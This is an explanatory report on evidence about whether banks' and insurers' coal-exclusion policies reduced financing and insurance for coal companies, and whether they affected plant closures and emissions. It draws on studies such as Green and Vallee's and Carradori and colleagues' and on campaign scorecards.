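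The withdrawals cannot account for all of the recent growth in American banks' coal financing. Urgewald found that between 2022 and 2025 it rose by 62% at Bank of America, to $2.3 billion, and by 45% at JPMorgan, to $2.2 billion. JPMorgan's exclusions were in force until October 2025, so much of its increase must have come from deals that the old policy allowed. Coal financing rose by 59% over the same period at Wells Fargo, which had abandoned its emissions targets rather than a coal exclusion policy.

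## Whether coal companies lost financing: studies of bank policies

JPMorgan's coal financing rose while its exclusion policy was still in force, so a bank with a coal policy can still finance coal companies. A policy hurts a coal company only if the bank turns down deals it would otherwise have done and the company can't get the money elsewhere. Green and Vallee (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2025) tested both conditions on 486 companies that together account for about three quarters of both the world's coal production and its coal power capacity.

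Some coal executives noticed a change. Green and Vallee quote Kevin Ball, finance chief of the Australian miner Whitehaven Coal, who said in 2020 that his company was "really well supported" by its banks. By 2023 he found it "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside money. But in many countries coal was also losing customers to gas, wind and solar, and companies with fewer customers have less need to borrow. The study's main difficulty is telling whether banks refused to lend to a company or the company didn't seek a loan.

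### Scoring a bank's policy

Green and Vallee collected 126 coal policy statements that 82 banks published between 2014 and 2021. They turned each statement into yes-or-no rules based on details such as whether the money is for a mine or a power plant, whether the borrower is already a client, and how much of its revenue comes from coal. They then checked 14 hypothetical financing requests against every policy. A policy's strength in a given year is the fraction of these requests that it forbids. A bank without a policy scores zero.

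MUFG's 2020 policy ruled out financing for new coal plants, but not for most new mines or for coal companies in general. The policy covers two of the 14 requests (project finance for a new plant, from a new client or an existing one), for a score of 0.14. Barclays' policy covers 13 once its last threshold takes effect in 2030, for a score of 0.93. Wells Fargo banned financing only for mountaintop removal, a kind of surface mining that isn't specified in any of the 14 requests, so its policy scores 0.

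In 2020, 73% of the banks with policies would have refused project finance for a new coal plant to a new client. Only 19% would have refused a general corporate loan to an existing client that ran coal plants and earned at least a fifth of its revenue from coal. The figure was 15% for a similar mining client.

The score gives every request the same weight, although a bank's refusal to make corporate loans usually matters more to a coal company than its refusal to provide one more type of project finance. Green and Vallee repeated their main test with Reclaim Finance's scores and found somewhat larger effects, so the equal weighting probably doesn't explain the results.

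### Whether the banks cut their lending

After adopting a coal policy, a bank provided about 26% less coal financing than its past financing and the general trend would predict, according to slides that Green and Vallee presented in September 2024. The figure covers loans and bond underwriting. Banks with stricter policies cut more.

That could simply mean that banks with declining coal clients found it cheap to give coal up. To check, Green and Vallee compared different banks' dealings with the same company in the same year:

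**log(1 + debt) = β × policy strength + company-year effect + bank effect + error**

Here debt is what one company raised through one bank in one year. The company-year effect controls for everything that changed the company's need for money that year, and the bank effect controls for lasting differences between banks. If a miner loses customers to cheap gas and needs less money in 2018, it should borrow less from all its banks. If it borrows 10% less from a bank with no policy and 40% less from a bank with a strict one, its need for money can't explain the gap.

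The companies raised significantly less from the stricter banks. The drop was more than twice as large for companies that depended heavily on coal as for the more diversified ones, which is what one would expect if banks were applying their revenue thresholds.

The comparison shows that the banks pulled back, but not why. A bank that had decided coal was a bad credit risk would also have cut its lending, and might have announced a policy to win praise for the cut. However, Green and Vallee found that earlier trends in a bank's coal lending did not predict whether it adopted a policy or how strict the policy was. The best predictors were the bank's size and whether it was European. But the 2015 Paris Agreement also increased regulatory scrutiny and reputational pressure on banks, as *Financed Emissions and Banks* (2026) points out, and some would probably have retreated without a written policy.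 For campaigners, whether the policies or the wider pressure caused the retreat matters less than whether bad loans did, because banks that left over bad loans would return to coal when it became profitable.

### Whether the companies found other lenders

A miner that loses one bank can try another, so the next test looks at each company's total borrowing. Green and Vallee could not simply compare companies that use strict banks with companies that don't, because a coal company can change its banks in response to their policies. They used old relationships instead:

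**exposure = sum over all banks of (bank's share of the company's financing in 2009–2013 × strength of the bank's policy this year)**

Suppose a mining company had raised 50% of its money through a bank that now scores 0.8, 30% through one that scores 0.14 and 20% through one with no policy. Its exposure is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.14, or about 0.44. A rival in the same country that had borrowed only through local banks without policies has an exposure of zero. Neither company chose its banks with coal policies in mind, because hardly any existed at the time. If the first company's borrowing falls further than its rival's as the policies come in, the policies are a likely reason.

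At least half of the companies had no exposure. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical difference between companies. The percentages for borrowing and assets are calculated from the coefficients in the two versions.

| Outcome | January 2024 draft | September 2024 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Debt raised per year, all companies | −20% | −18% |
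| Debt raised, companies most dependent on coal | −34% | −33% |
| Debt raised, small companies | −36% | −33% |
| Debt raised, mining companies | −27% | −23% |
| Debt raised, power companies | −7% (not significant) | −9% (not significant) |
| Total assets | −7% | −22% |

In the slides, Green and Vallee describe the overall fall in borrowing as about 15%, which matches a simpler calculation without controls for each country and year. The 18% in the table uses the same controls as the draft's 20%. The slides and the draft differ much more on assets, so the finding that exposed companies shrank is more reliable than either estimate of how much.

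Even the borrowing figures are less exact than they look. In many years a coal company raises no debt, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. Adding one to each amount before taking the logarithm avoids this, but the result then depends partly on whether debt is measured in dollars or millions of dollars. The draft's separate results for whether companies borrowed and how much they borrowed are easier to interpret. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered a company's chance of raising any debt in a given year by 3.2 percentage points, or 5.6% of the usual rate. Companies that did borrow did not raise significantly smaller amounts. The policies therefore seem to have worked mainly by stopping some deals altogether.

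The refinancing of CONSOL Energy, an American coal miner, shows how replacement works in a single loan. CONSOL had a $400 million revolving credit facility from 14 banks. When it asked for an extension, nine refused, among them Citigroup, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs. Those nine had supplied $282 million, so *s* in the leverage identity was about 0.7. Four of the remaining banks increased their commitments and five new ones joined, including City National Bank of West Virginia and Dollar Bank. Together they added $142 million, so *r* was about 0.5. CONSOL ended up with $260 million, mostly from regional banks, which was 35% less than before. Companies often hold credit lines in reserve, so the loss needn't have closed a mine.

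Across all the companies, Green and Vallee found no significant increase in borrowing from banks without policies, borrowing from banks new to the company, or share sales. The September slides show a small increase in lending by non-banks, though the evidence for it is weak. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out some replacement of the kind CONSOL managed.

The databases may miss some private loans, so Green and Vallee checked the regulatory filings of 38 listed American coal companies. They found only 41 missing deals, worth 1.4% of the debt they had already counted, and none came from non-banks alone. This suggests the databases miss little lending to listed American companies, but they could miss more lending to unlisted miners or to companies in Indonesia and India, which don't have to publish such contracts.

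### Plant closures and emissions

Green and Vallee then followed about 4,100 coal-fired generating units to see whether exposed owners closed them sooner. Before 2015, exposure made no clear difference. After 2015, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised a plant's yearly chance of closing by 41% compared with the earlier pattern.

The gap between exposed and unexposed plants was smaller than that. Before 2015, exposed plants were about 17% less likely to close in the same calculation, though this difference may be due to chance. Multiplying the two ratios (0.832 × 1.414) gives 1.18, so after 2015 an exposed plant was about 18% more likely to close than an unexposed one. If 2% of unexposed plants closed in a typical year, about 2.4% of exposed ones would.

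Green and Vallee also had emissions data for 396 plants in the United States, the European Union and Australia. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with a fall in annual emissions equal to about 8.5% of the plant's 2014 level. Some of these plants had closed, and others stayed open but emitted less. The September slides show no significant change in the plants' carbon emissions per unit of electricity, so the owners were probably running them less rather than making them cleaner.

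The study's financial results are hard to connect to its physical ones. Miners lost the most financing, but the study has no data on individual mines. Its results on closures and emissions are for power plants, whose owners did not borrow significantly less. Green and Vallee suggest that power companies could still borrow for other purposes, since many policies allow loans that help a company diversify. A utility might then close a coal plant it could no longer refinance and borrow the same amount for a wind farm. This is plausible, and the policies' exceptions are meant to allow it, but the data would look much the same if the utility had closed the plant because wind was cheaper.

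To estimate the effect on the world's emissions, Green and Vallee assume in their January draft that the policies made the average coal plant, weighted by capacity, 20% more likely to close each year. On that assumption, coal plants would have emitted about one gigaton (a billion tonnes) more greenhouse gas between 2015 and 2021 without the policies. The published abstract puts the reduction at 0.62 gigaton, probably because it accounts for emissions from the plants that replaced the lost electricity. Green and Vallee had left those emissions out of the draft and warned that including them could halve the figure. The abstract also refers to emissions from "energy production", where the draft referred to emissions from coal. The abstract doesn't explain the lower figure, and revised estimates may also have contributed to it.

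Coal plants emit roughly 10 gigatons a year, so 0.62 gigaton is a little under 1% of their emissions over seven years. Even this may be too high, because the calculation assumes that plants with unexposed owners operated as before. If an exposed company closes a plant and an unexposed rival runs its own for longer hours, the comparison includes the closure but not the extra coal the rival burns.

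The draft also projected that existing policies would save 15 gigatons of emissions by 2050. The savings would rise to 54 gigatons if every plant were as exposed to such policies as the average plant whose owner had used a bank with one. Keeping warming below 2°C would require savings of 126 gigatons. These projections use the older estimates, which don't account for replacement power. They also assume that banks keep their policies, but Bank of America, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs have not done so.

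### Cheap gas, cheap renewables and regulation

The American coal industry was declining well before most banks had coal policies. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 50% in 2005 to 30% in 2017, and an index of the largest listed American coal companies lost more than 90% of its value between 2011 and 2017, according to a Wells Fargo policy statement that Green and Vallee reproduce.

Gas, renewables and regulation all reduce a company's need to borrow, whoever the lender is. They cannot easily explain why a company borrowed less from banks with strict policies than from banks with lenient ones in the same year, so the research design is strong on that narrow point.

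Green and Vallee's evidence is weaker on a company's total borrowing. They compare exposed and unexposed companies within the same country and year, which controls for anything that affected all of a country's coal companies equally, such as a fall in the national gas price, a national subsidy for solar power or a national carbon tax. It doesn't control for differences within a country, such as cheaper gas near the gas fields or cheaper wind power in windy areas.

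American air pollution rules are a good example, because they took effect just as banks were adopting coal policies. *Burnout to Buildout*, a set of research slides on the American power industry, describes a rule on sulphur and nitrogen emissions that came into force in 2015 but applied only to eastern states. Limits on mercury took effect nationally in 2015 and 2016, but they applied to each generating unit, so they cost far more at a plant that lacked the necessary equipment than at one that had it.

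Such differences would distort the results only if the companies they hurt most had also done more business with banks that later adopted strict policies. Green and Vallee checked for this by comparing companies' borrowing between 2009 and 2013, before the policies. Exposed companies' borrowing grew slightly faster than other companies', and the difference disappeared after adjustment for country and size, so the exposed companies were not already in decline. The check can't rule out a shock that began in 2015, such as the air pollution rules.

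The test of plant closures seems more open to these objections than the test of borrowing. It groups plants by country but, unlike the emissions test, lists no separate control for each country and year. Its result may therefore partly reflect that countries whose companies used European banks were also closing more coal plants.

The borrowing result also depends heavily on a few banks. Green and Vallee calculated how much weight each bank's policy has in the overall estimate. ING has 37%, though it had arranged less than 1% of the coal industry's debt, and the top five banks together have 74%. The estimate based on ING alone is less than half the overall one, and JPMorgan's is close to zero, while Citigroup's and Standard Chartered's are several times larger. The overall estimate could therefore change noticeably if one or two banks had behaved differently.

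There is good evidence that banks with strict policies cut their coal lending, and reasonably good evidence that companies failed to replace all of it. The claim that emissions fell as a result needs more assumptions, and an effect of under 1% would be hard to distinguish from other influences on coal emissions at the time.

### Why other studies found no effect

Some American banks had restricted coal earlier, but only coal from mountaintop removal, in which miners blast away the top of a mountain to reach the seam. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023), in *Can Banks Save Mountains?*, compared lending before and after these policies, using differences in when banks adopted them. On average, the policies did not meaningfully change bank lending or the amount of mountaintop mining. Large banks, banks under media pressure and banks with business in the affected states were more likely to cut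 their loans. The economists suspect that banks announced the policies under pressure and to improve their green credentials.

The results differ from Green and Vallee's partly because the earlier policies covered only one way of mining coal, so a company that also mined in other ways might still qualify for a loan. Banks also had less and less of this business to refuse. According to Wells Fargo's statement, output from mines with mountaintop removal permits fell by more than 70% between 2008 and 2016. Poor compliance explains the rest of the difference, since the average bank with such a policy didn't reduce its lending. A mining company that lost one bank's financing could turn to the many banks still lending.

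Compliance alone isn't enough either. The banks in Operation Choke Point did withdraw, but they were too few to matter, and *r* was 1. Green and Vallee report this result from *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva, Slutzky and Xu, 2023). In coal, by contrast, the banks that provided most of the industry's debt adopted policies. Coal companies also need loans so large that they take a group of banks, and a group is harder to replace than a single lender.

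Broad climate pledges have had even less effect on polluters than narrow coal policies, judging by studies that Green and Vallee discuss. Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner (2023), in *Business as Usual*, found that banks with such pledges did not divest more than banks without them. Giannetti, Jasova, Loumioti and Mendicino (2023), in *"Glossy Green" Banks*, found that banks' environmental disclosures did not match their lending, which adds to a common worry that such disclosures can hide loans to polluting industries.

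Kacperczyk and Peydró (2022), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, studied banks that had joined the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' emissions targets against climate science. They found that these banks shifted credit between borrowers, partly by lending more to green companies, but the polluters' emissions did not fall. When Green and Vallee added exposure to the initiative's banks to their own test, the effect of coal policies stayed about the same. The effect of the initiative was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

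A rule against lending to any company that earns more than 30% of its revenue from coal gives a loan officer a reason to turn away a particular coal company this year, while a pledge to reach net zero by 2050 does not. The rule is also much easier for an outsider to check.

### Coal financing and coal use since 2022

Green and Vallee's data end in 2021, when most of the large banks' policies were new. Urgewald's totals for the following years show no decline. Commercial banks provided the coal industry with $114 billion in 2022, $120 billion in 2023, $115 billion in 2024 and $118 billion in 2025. Urgewald's previous edition showed a sharper dip and rebound, with $130 billion in 2024, so small year-to-year changes are unreliable.

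Urgewald reports that Chinese banks, which lend almost entirely at home, provided $289 billion of the four-year total of $467 billion. Banks elsewhere provided the other $178 billion (about $45 billion a year), including $67 billion from American banks and $28 billion from Japanese banks.

European Union banks, which have the strictest policies, nearly halved their annual coal financing over the four years, from $4.8 billion to $2.6 billion, by Urgewald's count. That $2.2 billion cut is small relative to the industry's size. Over the same period, Bank of America and JPMorgan together increased their annual coal financing by about $1.6 billion. Their increase was enough to offset most of the European cut, though the money didn't necessarily go to the same clients.

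The evidence of substitution is clearer in Indonesia. The country's banks almost tripled their coal financing between 2022 and 2024, from $1.4 billion to $4 billion, according to Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow* (2025), which presents Urgewald's earlier figures. Many European and Japanese banks would no longer finance new coal projects, and local banks tried to fill the gap. Japanese banks' coal financing fell by $2.8 billion in the same two years. In the Philippines, by contrast, domestic banks' coal financing fell by 96%. Many of the coal plants planned in Southeast Asia were no longer going ahead, so there was less to finance, and the fall is weak evidence of the effect of bank policies.

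Stand.earth also links three European banks' records to their coal thresholds. UBS, which excludes companies that get over 20% of their revenue from coal, cut its coal financing by 76% between 2022 and 2024. Barclays, which had only recently moved to a 30% threshold, increased its coal financing by 20%, and Deutsche Bank, with a 50% threshold, increased its by 151%. As one would expect, the banks with stricter thresholds had better records. But UBS's financing for all fossil fuels also fell by about 61% over the same period, based on figures in Banking on Climate Chaos, so its coal threshold can explain only part of the drop.

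Bank financing for companies planning to expand in coal has risen faster than coal financing overall. In 2025 the 65 largest banks provided $81 billion to companies planning new coal plants, 40% more than in 2024, and $84 billion to companies planning new mines, 77% more. The two sums overlap because some companies plan both. Chinese companies received more than four fifths of each. Urgewald's totals for thermal coal leave out much of the financing for steelmaking (metallurgical) coal. Banks provided almost $22 billion to developers of metallurgical coal between 2022 and 2024, according to Urgewald's *Metallurgical Coal Flush with Nearly $22 Billion from Banks* (2025).

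World coal demand was still growing in mid-2025, though more slowly, because growth in China and India outweighed the decline in rich countries, according to Axios' *Global financial industry retreat from coal hasn't cut its funding* (2025). Companies opened 97 gigawatts of new coal plants in 2025, the most since 2015. China accounted for 78 gigawatts, India for 10 and other countries for 9, according to data from the research group Global Energy Monitor reported in Lempriere's *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025* (2026). Urgewald counts another 606 planned coal power projects with a combined capacity of over 740 gigawatts, 70% of it Chinese and 18% Indian.

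Outside China and India, the number of countries with coal plants planned or under construction fell from 38 to 32 in a year. Turkey has one proposal left, down from 70 in 2015. Bank policies could have mattered most outside China and India, because developers there depended more on foreign lenders. But solar power became cheaper over the same decade, and China stopped backing new plants abroad in 2021, so a count of cancelled projects can't show how much of the decline was due to bank policies.

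Nearly 70% of the coal units due to retire in 2025 stayed open. European governments had postponed closures after the gas crisis of 2022, and the US government ordered several ageing plants to keep running. A bank's refusal to refinance an old plant has little effect when the government wants the plant open.

The world generated 0.6% less electricity from coal in 2025. China's coal capacity grew by 6% while its coal generation fell by 1.2%, and India's capacity grew by 3.8% while its generation fell by 2.9%. Chinese coal companies had no shortage of bank loans. They sold less electricity mainly because new wind and solar farms met most or all of the growth in demand.

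## Insure Our Future and the insurers that stopped covering coal

A mining company that loses its banks may still be able to pay for a mine from its profits, but it can't easily do without insurance. Peter Bosshard, who wrote a 2022 campaign report on insurers, called insurance "the Achilles heel of the fossil fuel industry" (Fortune, 2022). In the United States, a coal mine needs liability cover to get or renew its permit, and lenders usually insist on insurance before they finance a project.

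### Why campaigners chose insurers

Insurers lose little money by refusing to cover fossil fuel companies. *Within Our Power* (Khan, 2024) estimates that these companies provided under 2% of premiums at 28 large insurers in 2023. Most policies last a year, so an insurer can drop a client at the next renewal, while a bank may be committed to a five-year loan.

Fossil fuel insurance is fairly concentrated. Ten insurers collect up to half of the premiums fossil fuel companies pay, according to industry estimates cited in *Insurers' Carbon Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, 2026), the first systematic study of insurers' restrictions on fossil fuels. A few firms, including Munich Re and Swiss Re, dominate reinsurance. A small insurer can't safely cover a large power station without reinsurance, so if the big reinsurers refuse coal, it may have to refuse too.

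Campaigners also tell insurers that fossil fuels are bad for their business. Khan estimates that climate change cost the 28 insurers $10.6 billion in claims in 2023, almost as much as the $11.3 billion they collected from fossil fuel clients. But this gives a single insurer little reason to act, because an insurer that drops a coal mine loses the whole premium, while any reduction in storm damage is tiny and also benefits its competitors.

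Public pressure seems to matter more. Carradori and colleagues found that insurers based in countries with strong climate policies were more likely to restrict coal. Unlisted insurers were about 42 percentage points less likely to do so than those listed on a stock exchange, and specialty insurers were about 31 points less likely than others. Specialty insurers serve only businesses, so they have few customers who might leave in protest.

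### The campaign and its scorecard

Insure Our Future is an international coalition whose members include the Sunrise Project, Reclaim Finance, Urgewald and Public Citizen. It published its first scorecard in 2017. Each year it has graded the policies of up to 30 leading insurers and reinsurers, using their public statements and survey answers. Since 2018 it has scored coal policies from 0 to 10.

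Campaigners combine the scores with protests and with demands about particular projects. By December 2024, 29 insurers had refused to cover the East African Crude Oil Pipeline. Probitas 1492, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, ruled out insuring a planned coal mine in West Cumbria after a week of protests.

The number of insurers with coal policies rose from 35 in 2021 to 41 in 2022, according to Coal Action Network's *How global insurers compare on fossil fuels in 2022* (2022). The American insurers AIG and Travelers adopted coal policies in 2022. The totals for both years include insurers outside the scorecard. Of the 30 insurers on the scorecard, 24 restricted coal in 2023 and 25 in 2024.

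Insure Our Future also estimates how much of the market these insurers hold. In 2022 it put their share of primary insurance, which insurers sell directly to companies, at 39%. The figure a year earlier had been 14%. Six more policies could hardly have caused such a jump, even though AIG was the largest insurer of American coal. The 2024 scorecard has a revised series:

| Year | Primary market share of insurers restricting coal | Primary market share of insurers restricting oil and gas |
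|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Just over 6% | |
| 2018 | 12.9% | |
| 2019 | 23.2% | |
| 2020 | 26.5% | |
| 2021 | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| 2022 | 40.4% | 14.9% |
| 2023 | 40.8% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 41.4% | 19.7% |

In this series the share rises by only about 8 percentage points between 2021 and 2022. The rest of the reported jump probably came from a change in measurement, because the campaign now uses estimates from Insuramore, a market research firm, for 2020 onwards. The revised figures show steady growth until 2022 and almost none afterwards.

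Insurers' restrictions on coal can be narrow. Of the 25 insurers with restrictions in 2024, 18 excluded new coal mines and power plants, but only six excluded the companies developing them. Eight planned to phase out coal entirely, by 2030 in rich countries and by 2040 elsewhere. Allianz had the highest coal score, 7.6, while AIG scored 1.8. Five companies, including Berkshire Hathaway, scored zero.

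Reinsurers' coal policies often have another gap. A reinsurer can cover one named project, or it can sign a treaty to share the risks in another insurer's whole portfolio. A reinsurer that refuses only named coal projects may still cover coal mines through its treaties. Four reinsurers (Munich Re, Swiss Re, Hannover Re and SCOR) planned to drop coal from their treaties, but Khan describes their policies as vague.

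Khan also writes that new coal mines and power plants outside China are "increasingly uninsurable". If so, developers have found ways around the problem, since India is still opening coal plants.

### Matching mines to their insurers

Insurance contracts are normally secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether an insurer has kept its promise. But American coal mines have to show state regulators a certificate of liability insurance, which names each insurer and gives the dates of cover. Carradori and colleagues sought these records through freedom of information requests. Eight states supplied usable records, covering 9,745 policies at 456 mines between 2014 and mid-2024. These states produced 78% of American coal over the period, though more than two thirds of the mines were in West Virginia.

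The researchers traced each insurer on a certificate to its parent group, then looked up whether and when the group had announced a coal policy. Of the 46 groups that insured these mines, 11 adopted one during the period. Federal mine safety records showed how much coal each mine produced, how many people it employed and whether its owner had abandoned it.

The following results come from the February 2026 version of the study. Carradori and colleagues issued another revision in September 2026.

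### How far insurers kept their promises

After adopting a coal policy, insurers covered 16% fewer mines than insurers without one, accounting for earlier differences between the two groups. The mines they covered produced 56% less coal. Both estimates match those in the June 2025 version.

These declines are relative, however. As a group, the insurers that adopted policies covered about 200 mines throughout the period, while the number covered by the others grew from about 100 to nearly 300. Much of the 16% gap may therefore reflect growth at insurers without policies. AIG covered fewer mines over time, but Zurich became the main insurer among those with policies, even though it had the second-highest coal score in 2024.

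The estimate for coal volume is also hard to reconcile with the study's charts, which suggest that insurers mostly dropped smaller mines. The discrepancy may arise because the calculation gives every insurer equal weight, so a small insurer that drops its only large mine counts as much as AIG.

A stronger test compares insurers at the same mine. The average mine had about four insurers at a time, so when one of them adopted a coal policy, the researchers could see whether it was more likely than the others to leave:

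**no cover from this insurer = β × policy in force + mine-insurer effect + mine-quarter effect + error**

Green and Vallee used the same approach to compare banks lending to one company. Here the mine-quarter effect controls for anything that happened to the mine in that quarter, including a bank's refusal to lend. The mine-insurer effect controls for lasting differences in how often a particular insurer covered the mine.

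In the six quarters after adopting a policy on coal, an insurer became 12.8 percentage points less likely to cover a given mine, compared with insurers that never adopted one. The gap grew from 8.4 points in the first quarter to 18.3 by the fourth, then levelled off, as expected with one-year contracts. There was no significant gap before the policies, so they probably caused insurers to stop covering mines.

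The 12.8 points may still overstate how often insurers left. If an insurer with a policy leaves a mine and one without a policy replaces it, the comparison counts both the departure and the replacement.

Stricter policies led to more departures, so the campaign's scores seem to reflect real differences in how insurers act. Insurers withdrew general liability insurance, which covers claims by outsiders, but largely kept workers' compensation, which pays injured miners. Zurich's policy exempts workers' compensation, which may partly explain why it still covered so many mines. There is a good humanitarian case for the exemption, but the exemption also makes it easier for a mine to stay open.

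Large insurers remained important to the coal industry even after adopting restrictions. AIG, Liberty Mutual, Lloyd's, Swiss Re and Zurich covered at least 41% of American coal production in 2022, according to the Consumer Federation of America, and AIG alone covered almost 30%. AIG had only adopted its policy that year, but Khan still describes it as the largest insurer of American coal in 2024.

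### What happened to mines that lost cover

A mine's need for insurance works differently from its need for money. A company that can borrow only 80% of what it wants may build a smaller mine, but a mine with only 80% of its compulsory cover can't legally operate. Carradori and colleagues express this as a threshold:

**a mine can operate only if the cover from all its insurers ≥ the legal minimum**

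Suppose a mine needs at least $10 million of cover, and has $6 million from one insurer and $3 million from each of two others. It has to find another $1 million if one of the smaller insurers leaves, and $4 million if the largest leaves. A mine that depends heavily on one insurer is therefore more vulnerable, even if it has more cover than it needs.

To test whether insurers' coal policies closed mines, the researchers looked at who had insured each mine between 2014 and 2016, before the policies were adopted. They compared mines that had used at least one insurer that later adopted a coal policy with mines that had used none of those insurers. Mines in the first group were 3.6 percentage points more likely to be abandoned after the first of their insurers adopted a policy. That is a large increase, since mines were abandoned in only 11% of the quarterly records. Owners rarely reopen abandoned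 mines.

Among mines that stayed active throughout, employment fell by about 15%, or ten workers at a typical mine. Production fell by about 8%, but this could be due to chance.

Exposure raised the chance of abandonment by about 5 percentage points at mines with few insurers and made almost no difference at mines with many. It raised the chance by about 6 points at mines that had used the same insurer for at least two years and had no clear effect at the others. Both patterns are what the threshold would predict. Neither a mine's size nor its productivity made a significant difference.

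This pattern is the best reason to think that losing insurance caused some mines to close. The overall result is weaker than the evidence that insurers left, because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level and loses significance in an alternative test based on how many of a mine's insurers had adopted policies. Employment at exposed mines was also already changing before the policies, perhaps because owners expected trouble.

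The test of closures also has to compare different mines, unlike the earlier test, which compared insurers at the same mine. Companies that used large international insurers may also have used large international banks, many of which adopted coal policies in the same years. Banks could therefore have caused some of the closures attributed to insurers, and insurers could have caused some of those that Green and Vallee attribute to banks.

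### How coal companies replaced their cover

Mines mostly turned to insurers without policies restricting coal, mainly Houston and BrickStreet. Many of these insurers are hard for campaigners to influence. A specialty insurer without household customers or public shareholders has little to fear from a low score on the campaign's scorecard, which leaves out most of the companies that insured the American mines.

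Finding a new insurer can still be difficult. Carradori and colleagues cite a 2022 study of insurance in North Dakota, in which members of a coal trade association reported that insurers had refused to renew their policies. One company had only months to find other cover. CONSOL Energy, the miner that lost most of its banks, has warned investors that it might lose its insurance, as have Arch Resources and Alliance Resource Partners. These warnings show that coal companies took the problem seriously, but they don't show how often cover ran out, because companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk.

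A mine that changes insurers probably pays more, because fewer companies are competing for its business. The certificates don't show premiums, so the study couldn't measure how much more. State regulators also review insurers' prices, which may make it easier for an insurer to leave than to charge a very high premium.

A company can also insure itself, often through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. This satisfies a requirement for insurance but leaves the owner to pay for a disaster unless the captive buys reinsurance. Insure Our Future's scorecard, *Insuring Our Future* (2021), described the coal industry as squeezed into "last resort measures". But self-insurance was rare at American mines, possibly because captives are expensive to set up and have to satisfy regulators. Fewer than 20 certificates in the study mentioned self-insurance.

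Captives are much more common across fossil fuels as a whole. They collected 31.8% of the industry's premiums in 2024, compared with 7.5% in renewable energy, according to Insure Our Future's *Renewables Gallop As Fossil Fuels Stall* (2025). The fossil fuel share was already about 30% in 2020, judging by the growth rates in the same briefing, so the new restrictions did not cause a large shift to captives.

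Some energy companies use mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. The campaign examined 45 insurers and found that fossil fuel premiums rose notably in 2024 at only three, including Energy Insurance Mutual and Aviva, which had bought Probitas. A mutual owned by energy companies is unlikely to refuse them cover on climate grounds, but it may need reinsurance from companies that do refuse cover on those grounds.

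### Oil and gas

Insurers have been much slower to restrict coverage of oil and gas. Five major insurers adopted restrictions in 2021, seven in 2022 and four in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2024). By the end of 2024, 23 of the 30 on the scorecard had some restriction, but many of these restrictions applied only to unusually polluting or controversial sources, such as tar sands or Arctic drilling. Eleven European insurers and reinsurers refused to cover new oil and gas fields.

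About 80% of the primary market had no oil and gas restriction in both 2023 and 2024. Premiums from fossil fuel companies fell by about 2% a year after inflation between 2020 and 2024, which is too small a decline to suggest that oil and gas companies were losing access to insurance.

Even insurers that refuse to insure new gas fields often cover the terminals that export gas. Public Citizen and Rainforest Action Network used more than 50 freedom of information requests to identify at least 35 insurers of liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminals on the American Gulf Coast. They included Allianz, AXA, Swiss Re and Zurich, all among the scorecard's top six for fossil fuel policies.

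In 2024, Chubb, one of the world's largest insurers, dropped one of the projects, Rio Grande LNG in Texas. The decision followed protests by the Carrizo/Comecrudo Tribe, which says the project threatens its sacred sites. AIG then stepped in, so the terminal remained insured.

In October 2024 the Italian insurer Generali became the first to restrict every stage of oil and gas expansion, including LNG terminals and gas power plants. It refuses to insure any new oil and gas fields, but its rules on terminals and power plants apply only to companies it considers "transition laggards". In September 2025 it was still the only major insurer with an explicit policy to limit LNG expansion, according to Insure Our Future, though SCOR reported that it had not insured any new LNG projects that year.

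### The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance

In July 2021 eight of the largest insurers, including AXA, Allianz, Munich Re and Swiss Re, founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, a UN-backed group whose members promised to bring the emissions of the companies they insured to net zero by 2050. It grew to about 30 members.

Acting together gave insurers some protection against losing clients to one another, but it also created a legal risk. Although an insurer can generally choose its own customers, a court may treat an agreement among competitors to refuse the same customers as an illegal boycott. Members of the alliance had not agreed to drop particular companies, but American opponents argued that the members' common rules on setting emissions targets could restrict competition.

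Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in March 2023, citing antitrust risks, and Zurich followed in April. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the alliance's members questioning whether its requirements were legal. AXA, Allianz, Swiss Re and others left within weeks, and by the summer the alliance had lost more than half its members. It then stopped requiring members to set climate targets, and in April 2024 the UN replaced it with a looser discussion forum.

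The alliance's members were no more likely than other insurers to have a coal policy, but their policies were stricter by almost two points on the ten-point scale. The alliance may have encouraged members to adopt stricter policies, or it may have attracted insurers that already wanted to.

Insurers generally kept their own policies after leaving. The threat of antitrust action gave them a reason to stop cooperating, but not to abandon policies each had set alone. Some insurers tightened theirs. In 2024, a year after it left, Zurich stopped covering new oil and gas extraction and new metallurgical coal mines, following weeks of protests.

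S&P Global reported that by early 2025 climate targets for insurance underwriting had become a lower priority for executives. Munich Re left several more climate alliances that year. In June 2026 ShareAction graded 40 of the world's largest property and casualty insurers on their climate, biodiversity and social policies, and only Allianz and the Dutch insurer Achmea received a B, according to Asia Insurance Review's *Global insurers lag on climate action despite growing climate risks* (2026). Progress on climate had stalled since 2024, and the firms that run insurance syndicates at Lloyd's performed worst, according to O'Hanlon's *Charity accuses Lloyd's agents of 'underperforming' on climate change* (2026).

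That month CCR, a reinsurer backed by the French state, said it would make no new investments in companies developing oil and gas projects. Manickawasagar (2026), in *Fighting fossil fuel expansion*, called on similar public reinsurers in Britain, Spain and Italy to do the same. The pledge covers only CCR's own investments, so a company that loses CCR as an investor does not lose any insurance.

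## Sales of coal, oil and gas assets to private equity and other less scrutinized owners

A company under pressure over a mine or an oilfield can sell it. If an oil company emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and sells a field responsible for 3 million, its reported emissions fall by 30%. The field still emits 3 million tonnes a year, but its new owner may not have to publish the figure.

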